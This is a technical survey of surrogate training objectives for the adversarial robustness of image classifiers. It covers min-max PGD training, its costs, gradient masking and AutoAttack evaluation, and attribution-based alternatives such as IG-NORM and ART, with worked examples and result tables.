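# Surrogate objectives for adversarial robustness: alternatives to min-max training

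## What is min-max training, and what could replace it?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep its prediction when someone makes a small, deliberate change to the input. Image classifiers mostly lack it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a barely perceptible change to a picture can make a deep network assign the wrong class, and that the same change can fool a second network trained on different data. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples.

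Min-max training, which many papers call adversarial training, is the standard defence against adversarial examples. Each training step searches for the small change to the input that most increases the classifier's loss, then trains the classifier on the changed input. This method has withstood attacks better than almost any other defence, but the search is slow and can miss harmful changes, so it doesn't guarantee that the classifier is robust. Researchers therefore study surrogate objectives, which are easier to compute than the worst-case loss and can replace it in training.

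A claim of robustness must state the largest input change it covers. This limit is the perturbation budget, ε, and it is measured in a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so a budget of ε lets every pixel change by up to ε at once. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. With pixel values from 0 to 1, common ℓ∞ budgets are 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack at a stated budget. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) tested an undefended image classifier that got 84.19% of ImageNet pictures right. Its robust accuracy was zero at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, the smallest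 step that an eight-bit image can record.

### Logits, margin and cross-entropy

A classifier gives each class a score, its logit, and predicts the class with the highest one. Write z_i for the logit of class i and y for the correct class. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit:

margin = z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i

A positive margin means a correct prediction, a negative one a mistake. To turn logits into probabilities, the classifier exponentiates them and divides by the total, so p_i = e^{z_i} / Σ_j e^{z_j}. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class:

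cross-entropy = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j e^{z_j}

If a classifier gives three classes logits of 3, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct, the margin is 2, p_y is about 0.84 and the cross-entropy is about 0.17. If a change to the input moves the logits to 2, 2.5 and 0, the margin drops to −0.5, the prediction becomes wrong, and the cross-entropy rises to about 1.02.

The goal is to minimize classification error, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. This error jumps at the decision boundary and is flat everywhere else, so it has no useful gradient to train on. Cross-entropy is smooth and, if the logarithm is to base 2, is never less than the error. This is because a wrong answer means that the correct class has probability at most one half, which makes −log₂ p_y at least 1. Driving the average cross-entropy towards zero therefore drives the average error towards zero. In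 *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) accept this for ordinary inputs but deny that it holds for inputs an attacker has chosen.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote robust training as a single optimisation problem:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

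Here θ stands for the model's weights, L for the loss, and S for the set of changes δ within the budget. The inner maximisation is a search for the allowed change that raises the loss most on one example. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to make this largest loss small on average over the data. The formula is attractive because it covers every allowed change. If the inner maximum is close to zero for some input, no attack within the budget can fool the model on that input.

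For a deep network, however, nobody can compute that maximum exactly at any reasonable cost, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss here. One step under an ℓ∞ budget is

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(θ, x_t, y)) )

and it consists of three operations. First comes the input gradient ∇_x L, the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel. Then the step keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the same amount α, up or down. It can discard the magnitudes because each pixel has its own allowance under the ℓ∞ norm: moving one pixel to its limit takes nothing away from the others, so even a pixel with a tiny derivative is worth moving. Last, the projection Π puts back any pixel that has left the budget. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues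 used seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, counting pixel values from 0 to 255. A pixel that starts at 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. If it has reached 107 and its derivative is positive, the step takes it to 109 and the projection returns it to 108.

The search starts from a random point within the budget. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced an older attack, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size ε from the original input. Training on single steps takes less computation but goes wrong more easily. Random noise of the same size can't replace a search, because in high dimensions a random change almost never aligns with the few directions that do harm. In the 2014 paper, an MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of fast-gradient examples. Training with random pixel noise left the figure at 86.2% or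 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while training on fast-gradient examples reduced it to 17.9%.

Mądry and colleagues tested how well PGD finds the worst case by restarting it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The peaks it found were far apart but had nearly the same loss, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. The researchers acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist, so the loss PGD reaches is a lower bound on the true worst case, and the guarantee in the formula does not carry over to the trained network. The weight update is also approximate, because it takes the gradient at the changed input as if that input were fixed. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses and exact maximisers, but networks with the common ReLU activation, which has a kink at zero, satisfy neither condition. The adversarial loss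 still fell steadily in the experiments.

### What the search costs

A forward pass runs the input through the network, and a backward pass computes gradients. Ordinary training needs one of each per batch of examples. Every PGD step needs another pair, as Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, point out, so training with K steps takes

2(K + 1) passes per batch,

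or K + 1 times the ordinary cost. Three-step training (PGD-3) takes 8 passes instead of 2, seven-step training 16. Some papers quote a factor of K, as *Fast is better than free* (2020) does, which leaves out the weight update.

Measured times are close to what the formula predicts. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues timed a batch on eight graphics processors at 0.749 seconds for ordinary training and 2.943 seconds for PGD-3, a factor of 3.9 where the formula gives 4. On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues list 5,418 minutes for seven-step training and 780 for ordinary training, a factor of 6.9 where the formula gives 8. Some passes take more compute than others, which explains part of the difference. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) counts an ordinary training step as three forward passes and a PGD step as two, and estimates that ten-step training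 with a slightly more elaborate loss takes nine times as much compute as ordinary training.

These figures don't account for network size. Mądry and colleagues found that robust classification takes a larger network than ordinary classification, and that a small network trained against PGD may predict the same class for every input. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that counting this extra capacity further raises the compute needed relative to ordinary training.

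### Where the worst case has a formula

For a linear classifier no search is necessary. Let there be two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and let the score be w·x + b, with a positive score meaning class +1. The quantity y(w·x + b) then acts as the margin. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε can lower it by at most ε|w_i| through pixel i, and can do so at all pixels together by choosing δ_i = −yε·sign(w_i). The total fall is

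ε(|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_n|) = ε‖w‖₁

and the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss with the margin reduced by that amount:

max_δ L = g( −y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖₁ )

where g is an increasing function such as log(1 + e^t). The sum has one term per pixel, so it grows with the size of the image even when each change is too small to see. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell threes from sevens in MNIST. Its error was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% at ε = 0.25.

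The term ε‖w‖₁ is the drop in margin that a search for the worst allowed change would find in a single step. It is also ε times the ℓ1 norm of the score's gradient, since the gradient of w·x + b with respect to x is w. If the margin exceeds ε‖w‖₁, no allowed change can flip the prediction, so the margin divided by ‖w‖₁ is a certified radius, a distance within which the prediction provably stays the same. The same formula arises from an objective built on attributions, which divide a change in the model's output among the input features. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) proved in *Robust Attribution Regularization* that their objective reduces to exactly this formula for one-layer networks. In a deep network the gradient differs from point to point, and these quantities are no longer equal.

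Even in the linear case, it matters where the term enters the objective. In the formula it sits inside g, so it stops mattering once the margin is large enough, whereas an ordinary ℓ1 penalty added to the loss keeps penalizing the weights however large the margin gets. Goodfellow and colleagues successfully trained MNIST networks on adversarial examples at ε = 0.25, but an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of just 0.0025 left the network stuck above 5% training error.

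### Three kinds of surrogate

The word "surrogate" refers to two kinds of replacement in this literature. Cross-entropy is a surrogate for classification error, and min-max training relies on it as much as any alternative does. The alternatives also replace the worst-case loss, in three quite different ways.

Some alternatives keep the inner search but change what it optimises. Chen and colleagues search the neighbourhood of an input for the point where the attribution changes most, and penalise that change. In one version of their objective, the penalty is the largest absolute change in the loss. The total is then never smaller than the worst-case loss, because the largest absolute change is at least as big as the largest increase. In practice, this inequality does not provide a certificate, because a search that misses the maximum underestimates the penalty. Training is also no faster,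 because the inner loop remains. The method instead aims to keep explanations stable along with predictions. Robey and colleagues also keep the search, but apply it to the margin instead of the cross-entropy.

Search-free surrogates drop the inner maximisation. They treat the network as linear near each training input, where the loss could rise by about ε‖∇_x L‖₁, and penalise that quantity or a related one. The gradient penalty of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues takes 5 passes per batch, compared with 8 for PGD-3. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, list further penalties of this kind on the derivatives of the network's outputs, the curvature of the loss and the loss's departure from linearity. The last of these still uses a few PGD steps, so the distinction between search-free and search-based methods is not sharp.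 All these surrogates are estimates, and the true worst-case loss can be higher, because the slope at one point does not limit the loss elsewhere in the perturbation budget.

Provable bounds replace the search with a number that the worst case cannot exceed. The simplest way to compute one is layer by layer. If each layer stretches any change to its input by at most some factor, the whole network stretches it by at most the product of the factors. That product is an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of input change. The limit is valid but usually loose, because consecutive layers rarely stretch the same directions most. Suppose one layer doubles only the first coordinate and the next doubles only the second. Together they stretch any change by a factor of 2, but the product of their factors is 4. As Johnson and Rim put it, a network trained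 under such limits is constrained more tightly than robustness requires.

Provable bounds, like search-free penalties, need no PGD steps during training, which is one reason people confuse the two. Of the three methods, only a provable bound guarantees that a low training value means a low worst-case loss, because the bound is at least as large as that loss. The loss that PGD finds is at most the worst case, and a search-free estimate can be above or below it.

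### Gradient masking and the tests for it

Penalties on gradients and logits carry a special risk of gradient masking, because they act on the same quantities that attacks use to search for harmful changes to the input. With gradient masking, a model looks robust only because its gradients mislead the attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) stresses that a failed attack does not mean there are fewer harmful changes.

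Multiplying all the logits of a trained classifier by 1,000 can make PGD fail without removing any adversarial examples. The predictions stay the same, but the probability of the predicted class rounds to 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found a published CIFAR-10 model whose logits were large enough to cause this problem without rescaling. Attacking the cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while attacking a version of the margin that rescaling doesn't affect lowered it to 41.16%.

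Masking was common among early defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven depended on masking, through operations without a proper derivative, randomness, or computations so deep that gradients vanished or exploded. They fully broke six of the seven and partially broke the other. Min-max training was one of the two defences that did not depend on masking. They also listed warning signs of masking, such as a one-step attack doing better than a many-step one, or random guessing finding adversarial examples that the gradient attack had missed. However, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the list misses some cases and cannot serve as a conclusive test.

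Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy and the other the rescaled margin. The third looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. For all but one of 49 published models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The min-max model of Mądry and colleagues dropped only 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. AutoAttack has since become the common test of robustness, and Johnson and Rim still used it in August 2026, having found it reliably stronger than their own PGD attacks with thousands of iterations.

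AutoAttack is meant as a minimal test, and a defence that passes it may still fail against an attack designed for that defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen defences, nearly all of which their inventors had already tested with attacks of this kind. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that fitting an attack to a defence cannot be automated. A new surrogate therefore has to be tested against both AutoAttack and an attack that someone has designed for that surrogate.

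An attack can only give an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, while a proof gives a lower bound. The most robust MNIST model in Croce and Hein's comparison was trained for provable guarantees. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, and its true robust accuracy is certified to be at least 93.32%.

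## How can a constraint on attributions stand in for the worst-case loss?

When a small change to an image raises a classifier's loss, an attribution method assigns a share of the rise to each pixel. If the shares add up to the whole rise, a training objective that keeps every share small also keeps the rise small. Chen and colleagues based their objective on this link, although they mainly wanted to make explanations more stable. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou had shown in 2017 that an imperceptible change to an image could rearrange a model's attribution map, which shows which pixels mattered most, without changing the prediction. A doctor using such a map to see why a model calls a tissue sample malignant might then look at the wrong part of the sample.

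### Integrated gradients and completeness

Chen and colleagues use integrated gradients (IG), an attribution method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017. It takes a function f and two inputs, x and x′, and follows f along a path r(t) from one to the other, with r(0) = x and r(1) = x′. The attribution of pixel i is

IG_i(x, x′) = ∫₀¹ (∂f(r(t))/∂x_i) · r_i′(t) dt

where r_i′(t) is the speed at which pixel i changes along the path. On a straight path this speed is constant, so the attribution is the pixel's total change times the average derivative along the way.

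Integrated gradients satisfy the completeness axiom, which requires the attributions to add up to the change in the function:

Σ_i IG_i(x, x′) = f(x′) − f(x)

This follows from the chain rule. The expression inside the integral, summed over all pixels, is the rate at which f changes along the path, so integrating it gives the total change in f.

Attributions computed from a single gradient don't always add up to the change in the function's output. Let f(x) = x₁x₂, and suppose the input moves from (0, 0) to (1, 2), which takes f from 0 to 2. Both derivatives are zero at the start, so the gradient there gives attributions of zero. At the end the derivatives are 2 and 1, and multiplying them by the changes of 1 and 2 gives attributions of 2 and 2, which add up to 4. Integrating the gradient along the straight line between the two points gives each feature an attribution of 1, for the correct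 total of 2.

To explain a prediction, people normally start the path at a blank image and let f be the score of the predicted class. Chen and colleagues instead let f be the loss and run the path from a training image to a slightly altered copy. The attributions then divide up the change in loss, which an attacker wants to increase.

### The general objective and its special cases

Write ℓ(x) for the loss at input x, with the label and the weights held fixed. For each training example, Chen and colleagues minimise

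ℓ(x) + λ · max_{x′} s( IG(x, x′) )

Here x′ ranges over all inputs within the perturbation budget of x, s is some measure of the attributions' size, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The attributions can be computed for pixels or for the neurons of a hidden layer, because a path through pixel space also traces a path through the layer's activations.

Suppose that s simply adds up the attributions and that λ = 1. By completeness the sum is ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x), and the objective becomes

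ℓ(x) + max_{x′} ( ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x) ) = max_{x′} ℓ(x′)

This is exactly min-max training, for any path and any layer. So min-max training already constrains attributions, but only their total. Estimating the integral from the gradient at x alone and measuring size with a norm instead gives an input-gradient penalty.

Another special case treats the loss value itself as the only feature. It has a single attribution, ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x), whose size is its absolute value. With λ = 1 the objective is

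B = ℓ(x) + max_{x′} |ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x)|

B is never below the worst-case loss W = max ℓ(x′). For a loss that is never negative, such as cross-entropy, B also can't exceed 2W. If the largest change is a rise, B equals W. If it is a fall, the fall is at most ℓ(x), since the loss can't drop below zero, and so B ≤ 2ℓ(x) ≤ 2W. Together,

W ≤ B ≤ 2W

Suppose the loss is 1.0 at a training image and ranges from 0.1 to 1.2 within the budget. The worst-case loss is 1.2, but the largest change is the drop from 1.0 to 0.1, so B is 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9. Minimising B lowers the loss at the training image, but it also raises the loss at the nearby point where the classifier does best, and raising it there does nothing to stop an attack.

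If the loss is cross-entropy and B is below ln 2 (about 0.693), the correct class has more than half the probability at every point in the budget, so no allowed change can alter the prediction. As a partial converse, the factor of two guarantees that B is below ln 2 whenever the worst-case loss is below half of ln 2 (about 0.347), meaning that p_y stays above about 0.71 throughout the budget. Requiring B < ln 2 is stricter than necessary, because with ten classes a probability of 0.3 may be enough for the correct class to rank first. Checking the condition also requires the true maximum over x′, which PGD can miss.

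Chen and colleagues also wrote a version for an attacker who can shift the whole data distribution, within a limit on the average size of the changes. If s adds up the attributions, this version reduces to a robust prediction objective that Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi proposed in 2018. Replacing the limit with a penalty per unit of change splits the problem into a separate search around each training example. Chen and colleagues used only the objective above in their experiments because the resulting objective is so close to it.

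### When attributions cancel

Adding up attributions can hide large movements. Suppose a change to an image raises the loss by 3.0 through some pixels and lowers it by 2.9 through others. The sum is 0.1, so min-max training treats the change as nearly harmless, even though the explanation of the loss has shifted a great deal. The 1-norm adds up absolute values instead and gives 5.9. Chen and colleagues therefore chose it for IG-NORM, the first of the two objectives that they tested:

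ℓ(x) + λ · max_{x′} ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁

The absolute values of the attributions add up to at least the absolute value of their sum. With λ = 1, IG-NORM is therefore at least as large as B, which is at least as large as the worst-case loss. IG-NORM has no matching upper limit of 2W, because attributions can be huge even when the loss hardly changes.

Their second objective, IG-SUM-NORM, combines the sum with the 1-norm:

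max_{x′} { ℓ(x′) + β‖IG(x, x′)‖₁ }

This is min-max training with an extra attribution term inside the search. Its objective is at least as large as the worst-case loss for any β ≥ 0, whereas IG-NORM's can be smaller if λ is less than 1.

If the gradient of the loss were the same everywhere in the budget, the sum of the attributions and their 1-norm would have the same maximum. An attacker could reverse any pixel changes that lowered the loss, and no attribution would then be negative. In a one-layer model, the gradient varies in length but always points along the same line, and Chen and colleagues proved that the maxima still coincide.

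Suppose a one-layer model with weights w = (2, −1) gives an input of class +1 a score of 1.5. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^{−1.5}) = 0.201. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.1, an attacker can lower the score by at most ε‖w‖₁ = 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, to 1.2, which raises the loss to 0.263. The table lists the four changes to the input that use the full budget on both features.

| Change to the two features | New score | New loss | Attributions | Sum | 1-norm |
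|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, +0.1) | 1.2 | 0.263 | 0.041, 0.021 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| (−0.1, −0.1) | 1.4 | 0.220 | 0.038, −0.019 | 0.019 | 0.057 |
| (+0.1, +0.1) | 1.6 | 0.184 | −0.035, 0.018 | −0.018 | 0.053 |
| (+0.1, −0.1) | 1.8 | 0.153 | −0.032, −0.016 | −0.048 | 0.048 |

Attributions cancel in the two middle rows, but the change in the top row gives the largest sum and the largest 1-norm, both 0.062. Min-max training and IG-NORM with λ = 1 therefore both assign this example a value of 0.201 + 0.062 = 0.263. B assigns the same value because the largest fall in the loss, 0.048, is smaller than the largest rise.

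The proof uses the shape of the loss. For a one-layer model the 1-norm of the attributions is a product of two factors:

‖IG‖₁ = (average slope of the loss between the old score and the new one) × Σ_i |w_i δ_i|

The sum on the right reaches its maximum, ε‖w‖₁, whenever every feature moves by the full budget, as in all four rows. The average slope is greatest when the score falls furthest, because the logistic loss is convex and gets steeper as the score falls. The worst-case change maximises both factors at once. The theorem holds for any loss that is differentiable, convex and non-decreasing as the margin shrinks, so for such models, training for steady attributions is the same as training for robust predictions.

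### Training and results

Both objectives still require a PGD search, and in a deep network each step takes more computation than in min-max training because the quantity to maximise contains an integral of gradients. Chen and colleagues approximated this integral by a sum over points on the straight line from x to x′. On MNIST they used 40 PGD steps with ten points each, so one search needs 400 input gradients where ordinary PGD needs 40. Updating x′ also requires differentiating those gradients, which means computing second derivatives. The weight update requires second derivatives too, with 50 points in the sum.

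Chen and colleagues compared their objectives with min-max training on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and Flower (17 kinds of flower), with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3, 0.1, 8/255 and 8/255 respectively. They measured robust accuracy with PGD. To measure the stability of attributions, they used an attack by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou that changes the IG map as much as possible without changing the predicted class, then counted how many of the most important pixels remained in that group. All figures in the table are percentages.

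| Dataset | Robust accuracy: min-max | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM | Top-pixel overlap: min-max | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.47 | 81.43 | 88.17 | 62.56 | 71.36 | 72.45 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 73.01 | 65.95 | 70.26 | 46.12 | 59.22 | 72.08 |
| GTSRB | 83.24 | 75.24 | 77.12 | 68.85 | 74.81 | 74.04 |
| Flower | 41.91 | 24.26 | 47.06 | 55.87 | 64.68 | 66.33 |

IG-SUM-NORM's robust accuracy was 3 to 6 points below that of min-max training on three datasets, and IG-NORM's was 7 to 18 points below on all four, so Chen and colleagues are generous in calling the results comparable and sometimes better. IG-SUM-NORM did better on Flower, but that test set has only 136 images, and it got 64 right (47.06%) against 57 (41.91%) for min-max training. Flower is also where IG-NORM fell furthest behind min-max training, and the only dataset where Chen and colleagues set λ to 0.1,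 which gave up the guarantee that the objective is at least the worst-case loss. One dataset can't show whether this was the cause. Accuracy on unaltered images was within about two points of min-max training throughout.

The gain in stability is clearer, but it depends on the measure. Kendall's rank correlation compares the order of all pixels before and after the attack. By this measure, IG-NORM was slightly less stable than min-max training on Fashion-MNIST (0.617 against 0.625) and Flower (0.759 against 0.778), while IG-SUM-NORM was more stable on all four datasets. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test with plain gradient maps in place of IG, IG-SUM-NORM was still more stable on three datasets but less stable on Fashion-MNIST.

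The training did not work well. When it stopped on MNIST, the loss was typically around 1, while the attribution term of IG-NORM was still between 10 and 20. Chen and colleagues suggest that second derivatives may be numerically unstable in deep networks, or that the architecture may be unsuited to robust attributions. They also report that gradient descent became very unstable as networks got deeper. The results also depended heavily on the number of points in the approximate integral, which should matter little once it is large enough. As they varied this number from 10 to 100 on MNIST, the robust accuracy of IG-NORM jumped between 73% and 89% with no clear trend. The two settings with the highest robust accuracy had the second-lowest and the lowest overlap of top pixels. Chen and colleagues picked the setting with the most stable attributions, so the published 81.43% is not the best robust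 accuracy the method reached.

IG-NORM did worse in an outside test on CIFAR-10. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, ran its published code on a 20-layer network. Each pass through the data took 0.44 hours, compared with 0.24 for min-max training with 30 PGD steps. The best of several attempts reached a training accuracy of only 49.5%, while min-max training reached 82.9%. IG-NORM had by far the most stable attributions, but its network misclassified about half of its training images and so had learnt much less that an attack could disturb.

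Later penalties have narrowed the gap in robust accuracy. Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, kept the search of IG-SUM-NORM but changed the loss computed at the point it finds. One penalty concentrates the attributions of the correct class on a few pixels and spreads those of the runner-up class evenly over the image. Another penalises a change in attribution more heavily on pixels that mattered more to begin with. With the same architectures as Chen and colleagues, robust accuracy rose to 89.53% on MNIST, 71.61% on Fashion-MNIST and 82.33% on GTSRB, each within three points of min-max training. On Flower it reached 51.47%, or 70 of the 136 images. Training took up to 20–25% longer than with the original objectives.

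Sarkar and colleagues also argue that their loss can serve as a surrogate for the min-max objective, but their argument relies partly on the incorrect claim that the concentration penalty is never negative. The penalty is the distance of the runner-up class's attributions from an even spread, minus the same distance for the correct class. It is therefore negative whenever the correct class has the more concentrated attributions, which is what the penalty is meant to achieve. The loss improves robust accuracy in experiments, but it lacks the inequality that supports IG-SUM-NORM.

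### Matching the gradient to the image

Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, avoided the integral altogether. Their method, ART, takes the plain gradient of the correct class's logit as the attribution. In robust classifiers this gradient tends to look like the object in the picture, and ART trains for that resemblance directly. Write g(x) for the gradient at x. Singh and colleagues prove that

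max_δ ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ 2 · max_δ ‖g(x + δ) − (x + δ)‖ + ε

The image moves by at most ε. If the gradient stays close to the image throughout the budget, then it can't move far either.

The loss that ART minimises is only loosely related to this bound. It compares directions by cosine distance d, which is 0 when gradient and image point the same way, and it brings in the gradient g_j of the highest-scoring wrong class:

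log( 1 + exp( d(g_y, x) − d(g_j, x) ) )

Cosine distance ignores length, so a low value doesn't limit the size of the gradient. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two distances, so it can fall because the wrong class's gradient turns away from the image while the correct class's gradient doesn't change. ART still uses three PGD steps to search for the point where this loss is highest, then trains the network on both the loss and the cross-entropy at that point. It also still needs second derivatives. With ReLU activations, a logit's gradient is piecewise constant and has no useful derivative, so ART replaces ReLU with a smooth approximation in this part of the computation.

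On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, ART classified 89.84% of unaltered images correctly and min-max training with ten PGD steps 87.32%. Under a 40-step PGD attack, min-max training did better, with 44.07% to ART's 37.58%. The overlap of top pixels was 92.90% for ART and 69.00% for min-max training. Singh and colleagues checked for gradient masking and found that 500 attack steps lowered ART's robust accuracy only to 37.18%. A gradient-free attack was weaker than PGD, leaving 44.7% accuracy on a sample of 1,000 images. These results are evidence against obvious masking, though neither test is as demanding as AutoAttack. ART did better than min-max training under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 1.0, which neither model had trained against (39.65% compared with 29.68%). On Flower, it did far worse under the ℓ∞ attack (33.08% compared with 69.85%).

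The Flower result also shows how much the architecture matters. Chen and colleagues measured 41.91% for min-max training on this dataset at the same budget, with a much smaller network. Singh and colleagues compared their own results on the larger network with published figures for IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM on the smaller one, so the effect of the objective can't be separated from that of the architecture. Sarkar and colleagues later trained the larger architecture with their penalties and reached 74.26% on Flower, ahead of min-max training, and 85.17% on GTSRB, below min-max training's 87.49%.

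### Stable attributions without robust predictions

Keeping attributions stable doesn't always protect the prediction. A linear classifier is the simplest counterexample, because the gradient of its score is the same at every input. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to distinguish threes from sevens, and it failed almost completely under attack even though its gradient maps were perfectly stable.

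Wang and colleagues argue that better attributions should, in theory, lead to better predictions. If the gradient of the loss is small everywhere within the perturbation budget, neither the gradient nor the loss can change much. This argument is sound, but it shows that a small gradient makes both attributions and predictions stable, not that stable attributions make predictions stable. If the gradient is large but constant, the attributions are stable and the loss can still rise sharply.

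Completeness does provide a link, under a condition on how one measures change. Let A(x) be an attribution map that explains the score of the correct class, with attributions that add up to that score. Singh and colleagues point out that

|f_y(x) − f_y(x′)| ≤ ‖A(x) − A(x′)‖₁

so the score can't change by more than the map does. This inequality covers only the correct class's logit, and a prediction also depends on the others. It also needs a measure that registers the size of the attributions. A correlation doesn't. If three pixels have attributions of 4, 3 and 2, the score is 9. Subtract 3 from each and the attributions are 1, 0 and −1, with a score of 0. The correlation between the two maps is a perfect 1.

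The results in Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, fit this analysis. FAR is a general framework with two objectives. One adds the largest change in the attribution map to the ordinary loss at the original image. The other searches for the point where the loss and the change in the map are jointly largest:

ℓ(x) + λ · max_{x′} d( A(x′), A(x) )

max_{x′} { ℓ(x′) + λ · d( A(x′), A(x) ) }

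Here d is any smooth measure of dissimilarity. The second formula reduces to min-max training when λ = 0. Other choices of map and measure recover IG-NORM, IG-SUM-NORM and the alignment penalty of ART. Ivankay and colleagues tried a new combination of IG maps that start from a black image and a dissimilarity based on correlation. They call the first formula AAT and the second AdvAAT. The table gives the percentage robust accuracy under PGD, with the percentage overlap of top pixels in brackets.

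| Dataset | Min-max | AAT | AdvAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.7 (52) | 0.0 (76) | 77.1 (77) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 69.9 (71) | 0.01 (80) | 41.4 (81) |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.9 (66) | 0.4 (86) | 24.9 (90) |
| GTSRB | 66.7 (72) | 26.9 (75) | 65.9 (84) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 68.2 (81) | 0.02 (91) | 61.1 (90) |

AAT kept attributions more stable than min-max training did on all five datasets, but on four of them it left the classifier with almost no robust accuracy. Seven more MNIST runs with different starting weights reached only 4.3% to 9.1%. AdvAAT, whose search includes the loss at the altered image, recovered much of the robust accuracy but was always behind min-max training. On Fashion-MNIST, its robust accuracy fell as Ivankay and colleagues gave the attribution term more weight. They conclude that robust predictions make attributions more stable, but that stable attributions make predictions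 more robust only to a limited extent. They leave the explanation to future work. Part of it is probably that correlation does not depend on the total of the attributions, which ties an attribution map to the score.

Ivankay and colleagues also trained ART on MNIST, but its robust accuracy was only 2.6%. They trace the failure to the black background, which makes up most of an MNIST image. A black pixel has the value zero, so it contributes nothing to the match between gradient and image, however large the gradient is there. An attacker can still change that pixel as freely as any other. Rescaling the pixel values to run from −1 to 1 raised robust accuracy to 12.3%, about the same as their undefended network's 12.1%.

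### Stability from the learning rate

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, obtained steadier gradient maps without the search or the penalty by raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Large updates keep training out of regions where the loss curves sharply as the weights change. They prove that this also reduces how sharply the loss curves as the input changes, so the gradient map varies less from one input to the next. The proof assumes that training is close to convergence and that a certain ratio of activations to weights and gradients does not shrink as the learning rate grows.

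They tested the idea on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using a sensitivity score that is near zero when an attack can't change the direction of the attribution map and can reach about 2. For a 50-layer convolutional network, a large learning rate reduced the average score from 0.61 to 0.10 and raised accuracy from 77% to 83%, while taking no longer than ordinary training. An explicit penalty on the input gradient gave 0.11 and 84% but took about four times as long. Adversarial training gave 0.21 and 78%. For a vision transformer, which uses attention to relate image patches to one another, the score fell from 0.11 to 0.07.

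The benefit often doesn't extend to maps made from a transformer's attention weights. The usual softmax makes these weights add up to 1, and a large learning rate allows them to concentrate on a few patches, so an attack can move them further. When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced softmax with attention that doesn't normalise the weights, large learning rates made these maps steadier too, although the effect depended strongly on the activation function.

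The sensitivity score measures only differences in direction between gradient maps, because each map is first scaled to unit length. The accuracies above are for unaltered images. A classifier can score well on both and still have a gradient so large that a small change to an image flips its prediction.

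## Can limits on the output layer make a classifier robust?

A change to the input can alter the prediction only by changing the logits. Several training objectives therefore constrain only the logits and ignore how the input change is spread over the pixels. Some limit how far the logits move when the input changes, so each training step needs a changed input to compare with the original. Others only keep the logits small on ordinary or noisy images, which adds almost no computation. In early tests, the second group seemed to work nearly as well as min-max training, but stronger attacks removed most of its robustness.

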